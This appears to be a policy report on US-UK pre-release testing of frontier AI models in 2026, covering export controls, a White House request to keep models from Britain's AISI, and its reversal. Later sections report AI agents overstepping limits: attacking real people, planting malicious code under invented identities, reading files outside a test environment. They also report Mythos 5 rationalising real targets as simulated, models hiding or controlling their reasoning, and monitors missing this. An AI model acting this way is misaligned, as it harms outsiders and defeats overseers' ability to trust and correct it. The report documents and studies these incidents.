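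On 30 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

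In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments. The commitment on future models would cover Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September without British testing, but the reported terms don't require the company to withhold anything from AISI.

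The government also kept its influence after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The next day it announced that it had restored access to both models. It also offered the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

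The outcome did little to reassure foreign observers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach "volatile", and some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without any legal order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released the model to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* attributes the limited release to a government request and describes the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI could have shared a list it chose alone, so only Axios' account implies that the government had a say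 in which companies got the model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch, and told employees that the limited launch was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios reported from The Information. The limit lasted about two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

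OpenAI's freedom to refuse is harder to determine. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the ban on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI surely noticed. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. The cooperation therefore can't have started as a reaction to the ban. Still, the ban was in force when OpenAI announced the limits, and by then its executives knew what could happen to a company that displeased the Commerce Department.

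### Gold Eagle and the dispute over who chooses

The June order had called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and on 14 July the White House launched it under the name Gold Eagle. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that take part voluntarily. Companies with frontier models can now find flaws faster than software makers can fix them, and several may scan the same program. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent.

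Three days later CNBC, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. In the story, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two anonymous people said the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models. The government would reportedly have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases through programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak.

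A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. The official called all testing and meetings voluntary and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is accurate about the law in mid-July, because the export restrictions had ended and the June order had created no licensing requirement. It is much less accurate about the previous month, when Lutnick kept a list of approved Mythos users and OpenAI staggered a launch at officials' request.

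The claim about Gold Eagle is weaker. It comes from anonymous sources, and the order's description of the clearinghouse gives it no power over access to models. A different part of the order covers the choice of trusted partners and calls for developers to "collaborate" with the government on it. That could mean anything from consulting officials to giving them a veto, so the sources may be right about what officials intended even though the order doesn't require it.

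Opposition also came from Trump's own circle. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." He worried that American rules would slow American companies while the rest of the world ignored them.

### A framework that the public can't read

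The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the document. The framework is unclassified, although the order classifies the test of cyber abilities, and the threshold for covering a model is also classified. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

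Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies the next day, and some of its contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several offices would take part in a review of up to 30 days, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

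Employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan took this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model. That would be a considerable burden for a developer that uses its newest model in its own research.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Those reasons don't explain why the procedure is also secret, including which office makes a decision and how a company can challenge it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

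Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes technology regulation, reached a similar conclusion. He called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Smaller developers and those with open models feared that customers would prefer systems that looked government-approved. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a frontier AI bill, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where others could question it.

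The Center for American Progress agreed that the system amounted to licensing, but accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It asked Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review. On the evening of the ban, Anthropic had supported a similar power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

Developers can legally decline to take part in the framework, so "licensing" is too strong a word for it. The word fits the export ban better, because the ban required a licence.

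The system was vaguest about when US testing ended, which mattered to any foreign institute waiting its turn. The order sets a limit of 30 days, but neither the order nor the reported details of the framework explain what counts as a finished test or which of the several offices declares it finished. A developer that agreed to wait for the US government to test a model would therefore have to ask the government whether testing was finished.

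## The request of September 2026

The public learned of the September request on the 24th, but British testers had already missed one American model by then.

### Mythos 5.1 and the missing British test

On Tuesday 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 was open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). As in the previous generation, the two are the same model with different safeguards.

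Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the release. Its announcement, which Stan quotes, described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", which suggests a delay rather than a permanent refusal. It is unclear from the wording whether Anthropic or the government chose to limit access. The wording also seems to be about organisations that wanted to use the model, whereas AISI would have tested it.

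The US government did help decide who could use Mythos 5.1. Jones reported that approved life scientists get access through a verification programme, which Anthropic said it had developed with the government. Jones also mentions a second programme, for defensive security professionals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions says that the second programme would include Mythos 5.1 only "in the near future".

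Anthropic said Mythos 5.1, the model AISI missed, had the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released. In one test, the company gave the model a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the figures overstate the danger to Firefox users. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk because it had not seen the new kinds of attack that define the upper tier, but wrote that the model was getting closer.

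Other outsiders did test the model before its release. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had access for ten business days to study whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Two contractors, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards with more than 6,500 requests each, and the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the same safeguards. None of these three got Fable 5.1 to produce a complete working attack by itself.

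But these three companies tested the safeguards on the public version. The system card's summary cites four benchmarks for the underlying model's cyber abilities, but no testing by AISI. The summary in Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, did include AISI's tests on cyber ranges.

### The Financial Times report and the British reply

The Financial Times revealed the omission about a week after the launch, and other outlets had reported it by 9 September. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) says that people familiar with the matter told the newspaper the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

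Accounts differ on whom the British blamed. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a fear that only the US government would review frontier AI. The second fear proved more accurate, although the White House's request was not yet public.

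Semafor also reported that prominent organisations on the left and the right had written to ask the administration to publish its AI security framework. While the framework remained secret, outsiders couldn't check whether it told developers to keep models from allied governments until American testers had finished.

The British government avoided a public quarrel. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that AISI had not received Anthropic's latest model but said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK* (Koopman, 2026).

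De Zoete had a good example in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. AISI had tested Astra before its release. Astra was no safer to share. Jones noted that OpenAI classifies its cybersecurity capability as "critical". The danger of such models therefore can't by itself explain why AISI received Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

### The meetings at the United Nations

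Later that month, the dispute over who should oversee AI reached the United Nations in New York. President Trump and Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, met at UN headquarters on 22 September. During the meetings of 22 to 24 September, Burnham argued for common standards on AI and the heads of leading AI companies called for shared rules, but the United States refused.

Common standards could have made the order of testing less important, though they would not have settled which country tests a model first. A government can rely more on an ally's results when both use the same methods. Shared rules would also have given a developer something to cite if one government asked it to withhold a model from another government. Politico published its story on the last day of these meetings, so the White House had probably made its request before Burnham left New York.

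### The Politico report

On Thursday 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Their two sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico reported that the request came from ONCD.

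The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the White House had asked to go first "because they're American companies", and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

"US systems" could mean the AI models or American computer networks. In the first case, American testers would be checking the models' safeguards before anyone abroad received them. In the second, the government would be using each model to find and repair flaws in those networks while few others had it. The second meaning fits ONCD's job better, and also fits the June executive order, which gave cybersecurity agencies a leading role. Fixing American networks first is a reasonable motive for controlling when foreign companies get a model like Mythos. It is a weaker reason for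 keeping the model from a few government testers in an allied country, unless Washington doubted that they could keep it secure.

The other explanation, that the companies are American, is unrelated to any particular risk and would apply equally to a model with no dangerous abilities.

A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on Friday 25 September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, while the White House replied to neither outlet, according to Stan. Reuters got no immediate response from any of the three.

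All three sources for the request are anonymous, but there is little reason to doubt that the White House made it, because one source was a member of the administration who defended it and another spoke for the British government, which stood to lose from it. The details are less certain. Politico is the source for ONCD's role, and Bloomberg's British official may have known only what the companies told AISI. No one has published the text of the request, if there was one, and the reports give neither a date nor a time limit for the American tests.

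The reports also name only two companies. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) had listed Google, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as a major developer of closed models, which the American review covers. A policy for every new frontier model should have applied to Google too. Perhaps Google had no new model ready that month, or the policy was narrower than the official claimed.

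### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Koopman wrote that Anthropic "appears to have already followed the request", and Stan passed on a similar judgement from Politico. Both were right to be cautious. If ONCD made the request after 1 September, it can't have caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, though officials might have asked for the same thing earlier in another form.

The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations doesn't explain the decision either. As Ticong pointed out, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI was allowed to test it. Something must have changed between July, when AISI was testing Mythos 5, and the beginning of September.

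One change was in Washington, where the White House completed its voluntary framework in early August. The executive order behind the framework gave the government access before the models' release to "other trusted partners". Anthropic had already promised in June to cooperate with officials on protocols for future models. Its announcement on 1 September mentioned coordination with the US government, and the official quoted by Politico spoke of an existing policy. These facts suggest that Anthropic was following the US government's wishes when it launched the model, whether or not ONCD had yet mentioned AISI by name.

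The other change was the accident at AISI. In 122 runs of a cyber test, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, according to Ticong. In one case, an agent tried to covertly add harmful code to a real open-source project, using invented identities to persuade the maintainer, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm.

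Anthropic acknowledged the episode in August and blamed failures in security controls and the model's behaviour. It then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. A review of AISI's transcripts was still pending when Ticong wrote on 10 September. Anthropic therefore had a reason to postpone another British cyber test even without a request from Washington.

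The pause fits the system card fairly well. The outside cyber tests it describes were attacks on Fable 5.1's safeguards, and Anthropic ran the main tests of Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities itself. But a pause in cyber evaluations wouldn't explain why AISI couldn't study the model's biological abilities, for example. The pause also didn't end outside testing altogether. One external partner observed the new model exploiting a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

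The US government's wishes are more likely than the accident to have been the main cause, mostly because Anthropic cited its coordination with the government in its announcement. The accident may have made it easier for Anthropic to agree. It could also have persuaded American officials that they should see new models first, although none of the officials quoted in the reports mentioned it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claim of a policy

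AISI could have tested Astra even if, as the official claimed, the US-first review applied to every new frontier model. The request was for AISI to wait, so American testers could have finished with Astra and left AISI time to test it before 3 September. Jones wrote that AISI tested Astra "last week", meaning the week of its release, which would leave room for an earlier American review. But that is a loose phrase in a news story, and AISI might have begun well before then.

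Koopman reports de Zoete's statement about Astra without mentioning an American test. If American testers had not finished first, either OpenAI ignored the policy or the White House had not yet told the company about it. The second seems more likely, because OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request in June.

The claim is less accurate as a description of earlier practice. In 2024 AISI tested American models without waiting for the US institute to finish. The official may have meant only 2026, but the claim is doubtful even for that year. Before Fable 5 launched in June, AISI helped test its safeguards alongside the US government rather than after it.

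The June request about GPT-5.6 is also a weak precedent, because it concerned which customers could have the model. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, so a policy of this kind could hardly have been more than three months old when the official described it as covering every new model. It might have begun with the August framework, in which case Mythos 5.1 and Astra would have been among the first models it covered.

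### A request with pressure behind it

The reports disagree slightly on whether the White House gave an order. Koopman's headline says it told the companies to hold back, but the article says it asked them to. Stan and Reuters also describe a request. The Straits Times combined the two in October, writing of a "decision" that "requested" developers not to share their models.

"Request" is the better word because none of these accounts cites a law, a licence requirement or a penalty, and ONCD has no power of its own to stop a company from showing a model to a foreign government. The June executive order made cooperation voluntary, and a White House official repeated in July that companies decide when to release their models, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful*. Giving a model to AISI for testing isn't strictly a release,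 but it would be strange if a company could sell a model to the public but not show it to British officials first.

The administration could have tried to use export controls, a stronger tool than a request, as it had in June against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A test by British officials would involve foreign nationals using the model, the kind of use the June order prohibited without a licence. But there is no report of a new letter from the Commerce Department in September.

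Anthropic could not treat the request as mere advice, because Lutnick had warned that he could bring back the June restrictions if the company broke its commitments. Refusing the request might not have broken those commitments, but Lutnick would have been the first to judge whether it did. OpenAI had made no such public bargain, but it had seen the government shut down its main rival's best models worldwide.

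The Straits Times reported that, after the reversal, developers could give Britain early access "without running afoul of" the Trump administration. This wording also suggests that companies worried more about displeasing the government than about breaking a law.

### One withheld model or two

The clearest case of a withheld model is Mythos 5.1. A second article, published on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026), implies that there was another. It describes the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

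This is probably a misreading. Stan, Koopman and Reuters describe a request that covers new models in general, and Mythos 5.1 is the only model that Stan and Koopman identify as withheld. The second "time" may be the same omission, which the Financial Times reported early in the month and Politico reported again near the end. Kelly's article quotes neither company on the three models and names no source for the claim that AISI had failed to get them.

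The dates also don't fit the connection well. The three models had been out for two days when Politico published its story. AISI could presumably use the public versions by then, as any customer could, so a request to withhold those versions would have achieved nothing. ONCD might have made its request before the launch, and AISI might have missed the chance to test the models early. That would be a second case, and the first involving OpenAI, but there is no good evidence for it.

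There is no proof that OpenAI complied with the request. According to Politico, OpenAI received it. The company declined to discuss it. Astra is the only OpenAI model documented as being tested in Britain in September 2026, and AISI had access to it before its release.

### Whether the request broke a commitment

The request did not breach any published agreement between the two governments, because no such agreement guaranteed AISI early access or set an order of testing. The US government could still have shared information, as it had said it intended to, by testing each model first and then giving AISI the results, but none of the reports mentions an offer to do this.

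The American agreements with the two companies don't help Britain either, because it isn't a party to them. They might even have supported Washington's position. In May a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). If the updated terms gave American testers access first, a company that gave AISI a model first would have broken its agreement with its own government. There is no public evidence that the terms included this.

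AISI has its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but testing in Britain is voluntary, so Anthropic could probably decline to submit a model without breaking its agreement. Neither the Cabinet Office nor de Zoete accused it of a breach, though both had reason to be tactful, because AISI would need Anthropic's goodwill to test the next model.

Britain has a stronger complaint about the spirit of the partnership. In 2024 the Americans promised seamless cooperation, and the two institutes examined unreleased models together. A White House office privately asking companies to keep AISI waiting is hard to reconcile with that. But the Americans had never promised to continue the joint testing, which the request asked companies to replace with a queue. By the end of September, Mythos 5.1 was the only documented case in which AISI had lost its place.

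## What a US-first order means for British testing

A US-first review leaves British testers less time before launch, and how much less depends on the launch schedule. Suppose a near-final model exists L weeks before the planned launch, the American review takes R weeks, and the developer delays the launch by D weeks. AISI can start when the Americans finish, so it has L + D − R weeks before launch, or none if that number is negative. With illustrative values of L = 4 and R = 3, AISI has 1 + D weeks.

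| Arrangement | American testers | British testers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel testing, launch on schedule | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| US-first, launch on schedule (D = 0) | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| US-first, launch two weeks late (D = 2) | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

One week would barely cover AISI's first round of automated tests and would leave the developer almost no time to fix anything. Three weeks would also allow some manual testing, but not the several weeks of red-teaming that follow an alarming result.

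Britain could easily do worse than this. If a developer submitted its model 30 days before launch and American officials used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI would get no time to test the model before launch unless the launch slipped. The developer sets the launch date and has little reason to postpone it for AISI, since a delay costs it sales and AISI cannot penalise it for launching on time.

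### What AISI found in 2026

How much the lost weeks matter depends on what AISI would have found during them. AISI's best-known results of the year are probably in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers the model Anthropic announced on 7 April. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

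AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

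Both ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI compared the model's scores with those of other models but not with any findings by Anthropic or CAISI, so the scores don't show whether a second tester adds anything.

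A follow-up test offers a modest argument for waiting. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Whoever tests first may be measuring a weaker model than customers will get, and a country that tests second runs less of that risk. But two institutes testing in parallel could also reduce it by repeating their main tests on the final version.

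GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of what a second tester contributes, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's pre-release results alongside the company's own. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, while Astra never attacked it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its warning that a clean result in such a test doesn't prove a model will respect every restriction.

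AISI's result supports the warning. AISI also set Astra difficult cyber challenges, but in simulations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as attacking open-source projects. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and AISI couldn't tell how far this affected its behaviour.

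AISI also tested whether people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The results mostly confirmed and sharpened OpenAI's findings. Both organisations found a large increase in Astra's ability to control what it writes there. AISI also measured how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

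OpenAI gives outside users summaries of a model's reasoning, but AISI found that up to 80% of these were missing in its long cyber simulations. Anyone relying on the summaries to monitor Astra could have missed most of its reasoning.

OpenAI's sections on alignment and monitoring include outside results from AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, but none from CAISI, so readers can't compare British and American findings on these points. AISI received Astra early but still didn't have time to finish testing how well monitors would work while the model carried out long tasks. It said the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

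AISI later ran a version of the supply-chain test on eight models, using 100 simulated scenarios. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider unconnected to its task.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
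| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it judged that the model behaved roughly like Opus 4.8, but the two were far apart in AISI's test. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic's judgement covered many kinds of behaviour and AISI's test covered only one. The table may also overstate the gap, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before the end, and when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it would do.

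Ticong reported that Anthropic had found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, the model that AISI missed in September. The rate for an earlier Mythos model was roughly 80%. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. The two tests probably counted different things, and the newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment. A government with only one of these figures could be badly wrong about the model. AISI published its figure on 23 October, more than seven weeks after the launch.

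### The security case and the replies to it

One can expand the official's argument for securing US systems first as follows. Until the flaws that a model like Mythos can find in American software are repaired, anyone else with the model can find them too, and every extra holder makes a leak more likely. American agencies should therefore get the model first and use the time to make repairs.

AISI's results support the first step, because they showed that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack unaided. Giving a model to testers is also riskier than giving it to ordinary customers, because testers often work with the safeguards off. This risk will probably grow because, as the London defence think tank RUSI argued in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

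The leak argument is weaker when many people already have the model, because one more holder then raises the risk by a smaller proportion. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. Adding a second holder roughly doubles the chance of a leak, from 1% to 2%. Adding an eleventh raises it only from 9.6% to 10.5%. A model close to launch may well be nearer to the second case. For example, Anthropic let METR, a private organisation, use Mythos 5.1 before its release.

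The risk from theft also depends on what a thief could take. AISI did at least some of its work on Astra through OpenAI's API, which doesn't require a copy of the model. A thief who broke into AISI's systems might therefore get login details, which OpenAI could cancel, but not Astra itself. The risk would still be serious, because the thief might also get AISI's notes on how to defeat the safeguards.

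Britain can also point to its intelligence ties, since it would be odd for Washington to trust Britain with secret intelligence but not with a few weeks' use of a model that is about to go on sale. The two countries belong to the Five Eyes alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. AISI's *Incident Report*, its account of the July accident, mentions a joint call by the five countries' cyber agencies for better basic security. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on using frontier models for defence.

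Washington can fairly reply that AISI is a research organisation in a science department, not an intelligence agency. American officials could tell the National Cyber Security Centre about particular flaws without letting AISI use the model. Britain would also benefit from American patches to software that both countries use. But warnings and patches would cover only the flaws that American testers had found. They wouldn't let Britain check the American work, and Britain would learn little from them about a model's biological abilities.

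A month's delay would make a second independent test by AISI less useful for finding faults that a developer can fix. In 2025 AISI spent months attacking prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards while the company repaired them, and a tester who arrives in the final week can't do that. A defender of US-first review could still argue that AISI's results would be just as useful a month later. This is partly true, since AISI produced its most revealing figures on Mythos 5 after the launch.

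The two institutes can still work together when neither has to wait for access to a model. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. This is only a partial precedent, because the US government had no early access to protect.

On balance, the security case supports a short head start for American cyber agencies when a model is as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, but not for every new frontier model. A small group of British testers working in parallel under strict access rules would add little risk. This assumes that AISI can run such tests safely, which it failed to do in July 2026.

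### The accident of July 2026

The accident happened during a routine AISI comparison of two cyber ranges, which involved 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. AISI's figures imply that this happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

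AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI accepted much of the blame. Testers commonly gave agents open internet access and turned off cyber filters, but AISI had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. The runs had no purpose-built monitoring. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going beyond the task, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes don't explain all the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

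AISI then promised tighter network controls on its cyber ranges, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It also arranged for METR to review the incident.

The accident is evidence that AISI's controls had fallen behind the models it was testing, but not that AISI leaks. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI did not report that anyone had stolen a model. The danger came from running the test, so it would have been much the same whether AISI tested before or after the Americans.

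American companies and their contractors had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment put them online. Anthropic later counted four, all in tests built by the same partner. OpenAI disclosed an incident in tests by Irregular, one of its evaluation partners. These cases make AISI look less unusual, but they don't show how CAISI or the National Security Agency would have managed.

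Outsiders gave AISI some credit for its openness. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* was blunt about the failure but called AISI's 35-page technical report "admirably thorough". OpenAI, whose model was involved, thanked AISI and said it looked forward to continuing their work together.

None of the reports on the September request gives the accident as a reason for it. Ticong covered the accident and the withholding of Mythos 5.1 in the same article, but it was published two weeks before the request became public.

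### The investigations of Mythos 5

AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. During the accident, the model had described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake.

The researchers used compaction, in which software replaces the record of an AI agent's earlier work with a summary so that the agent can continue a long task. They took the summary from just before a key step and added facts showing that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model carry on, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the target.

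Once about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the target was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the person in charge was an AI agent because the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they admit their evidence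 for this is indirect.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, but it also showed more signs of suspecting that its alignment was being tested, so it may not behave as well in real work. All the experiments were simulated cyber exercises, and the researchers had to rely heavily on the models' written reasoning.

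Anthropic published a separate analysis of the accident. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their inquiries weren't entirely independent. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a third inquiry. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic had already found a similar bias in another incident involving Mythos 5. It had also concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's false explanation made its actions look acceptable.

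A tester with one week could have measured how often Mythos 5 attacked, but probably couldn't have worked out why. AISI's investigation took nearly three months and required access to the models' full reasoning and to versions with the cyber filters off. Järviniemi and colleagues had that access to Mythos 5.1 too, so by late October AISI had been able to study in depth the model it hadn't received before launch.

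## The October reversal and access since then

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the request, the Telegraph was the first to report that the White House had dropped its objection to British testing. AISI published its work on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on 23 October.

### The Telegraph story and the British confirmation

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the Telegraph's account. According to that account, the Trump administration reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Google's inclusion is surprising because the September reports mentioned only Anthropic and OpenAI. It gives some support to the American official who said the policy covered every new frontier model, though the Telegraph may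 just have listed the three big developers that AISI deals with.

Reuters repeated the story without confirming it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions, according to the version of its report in The Straits Times, and no one on the American side seems to have confirmed the story since.

The British government came close to confirming it the next day. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) described several weeks of work with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. This work included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and discussions at the UN General Assembly in New York. Narayan also said that AISI scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models,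 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

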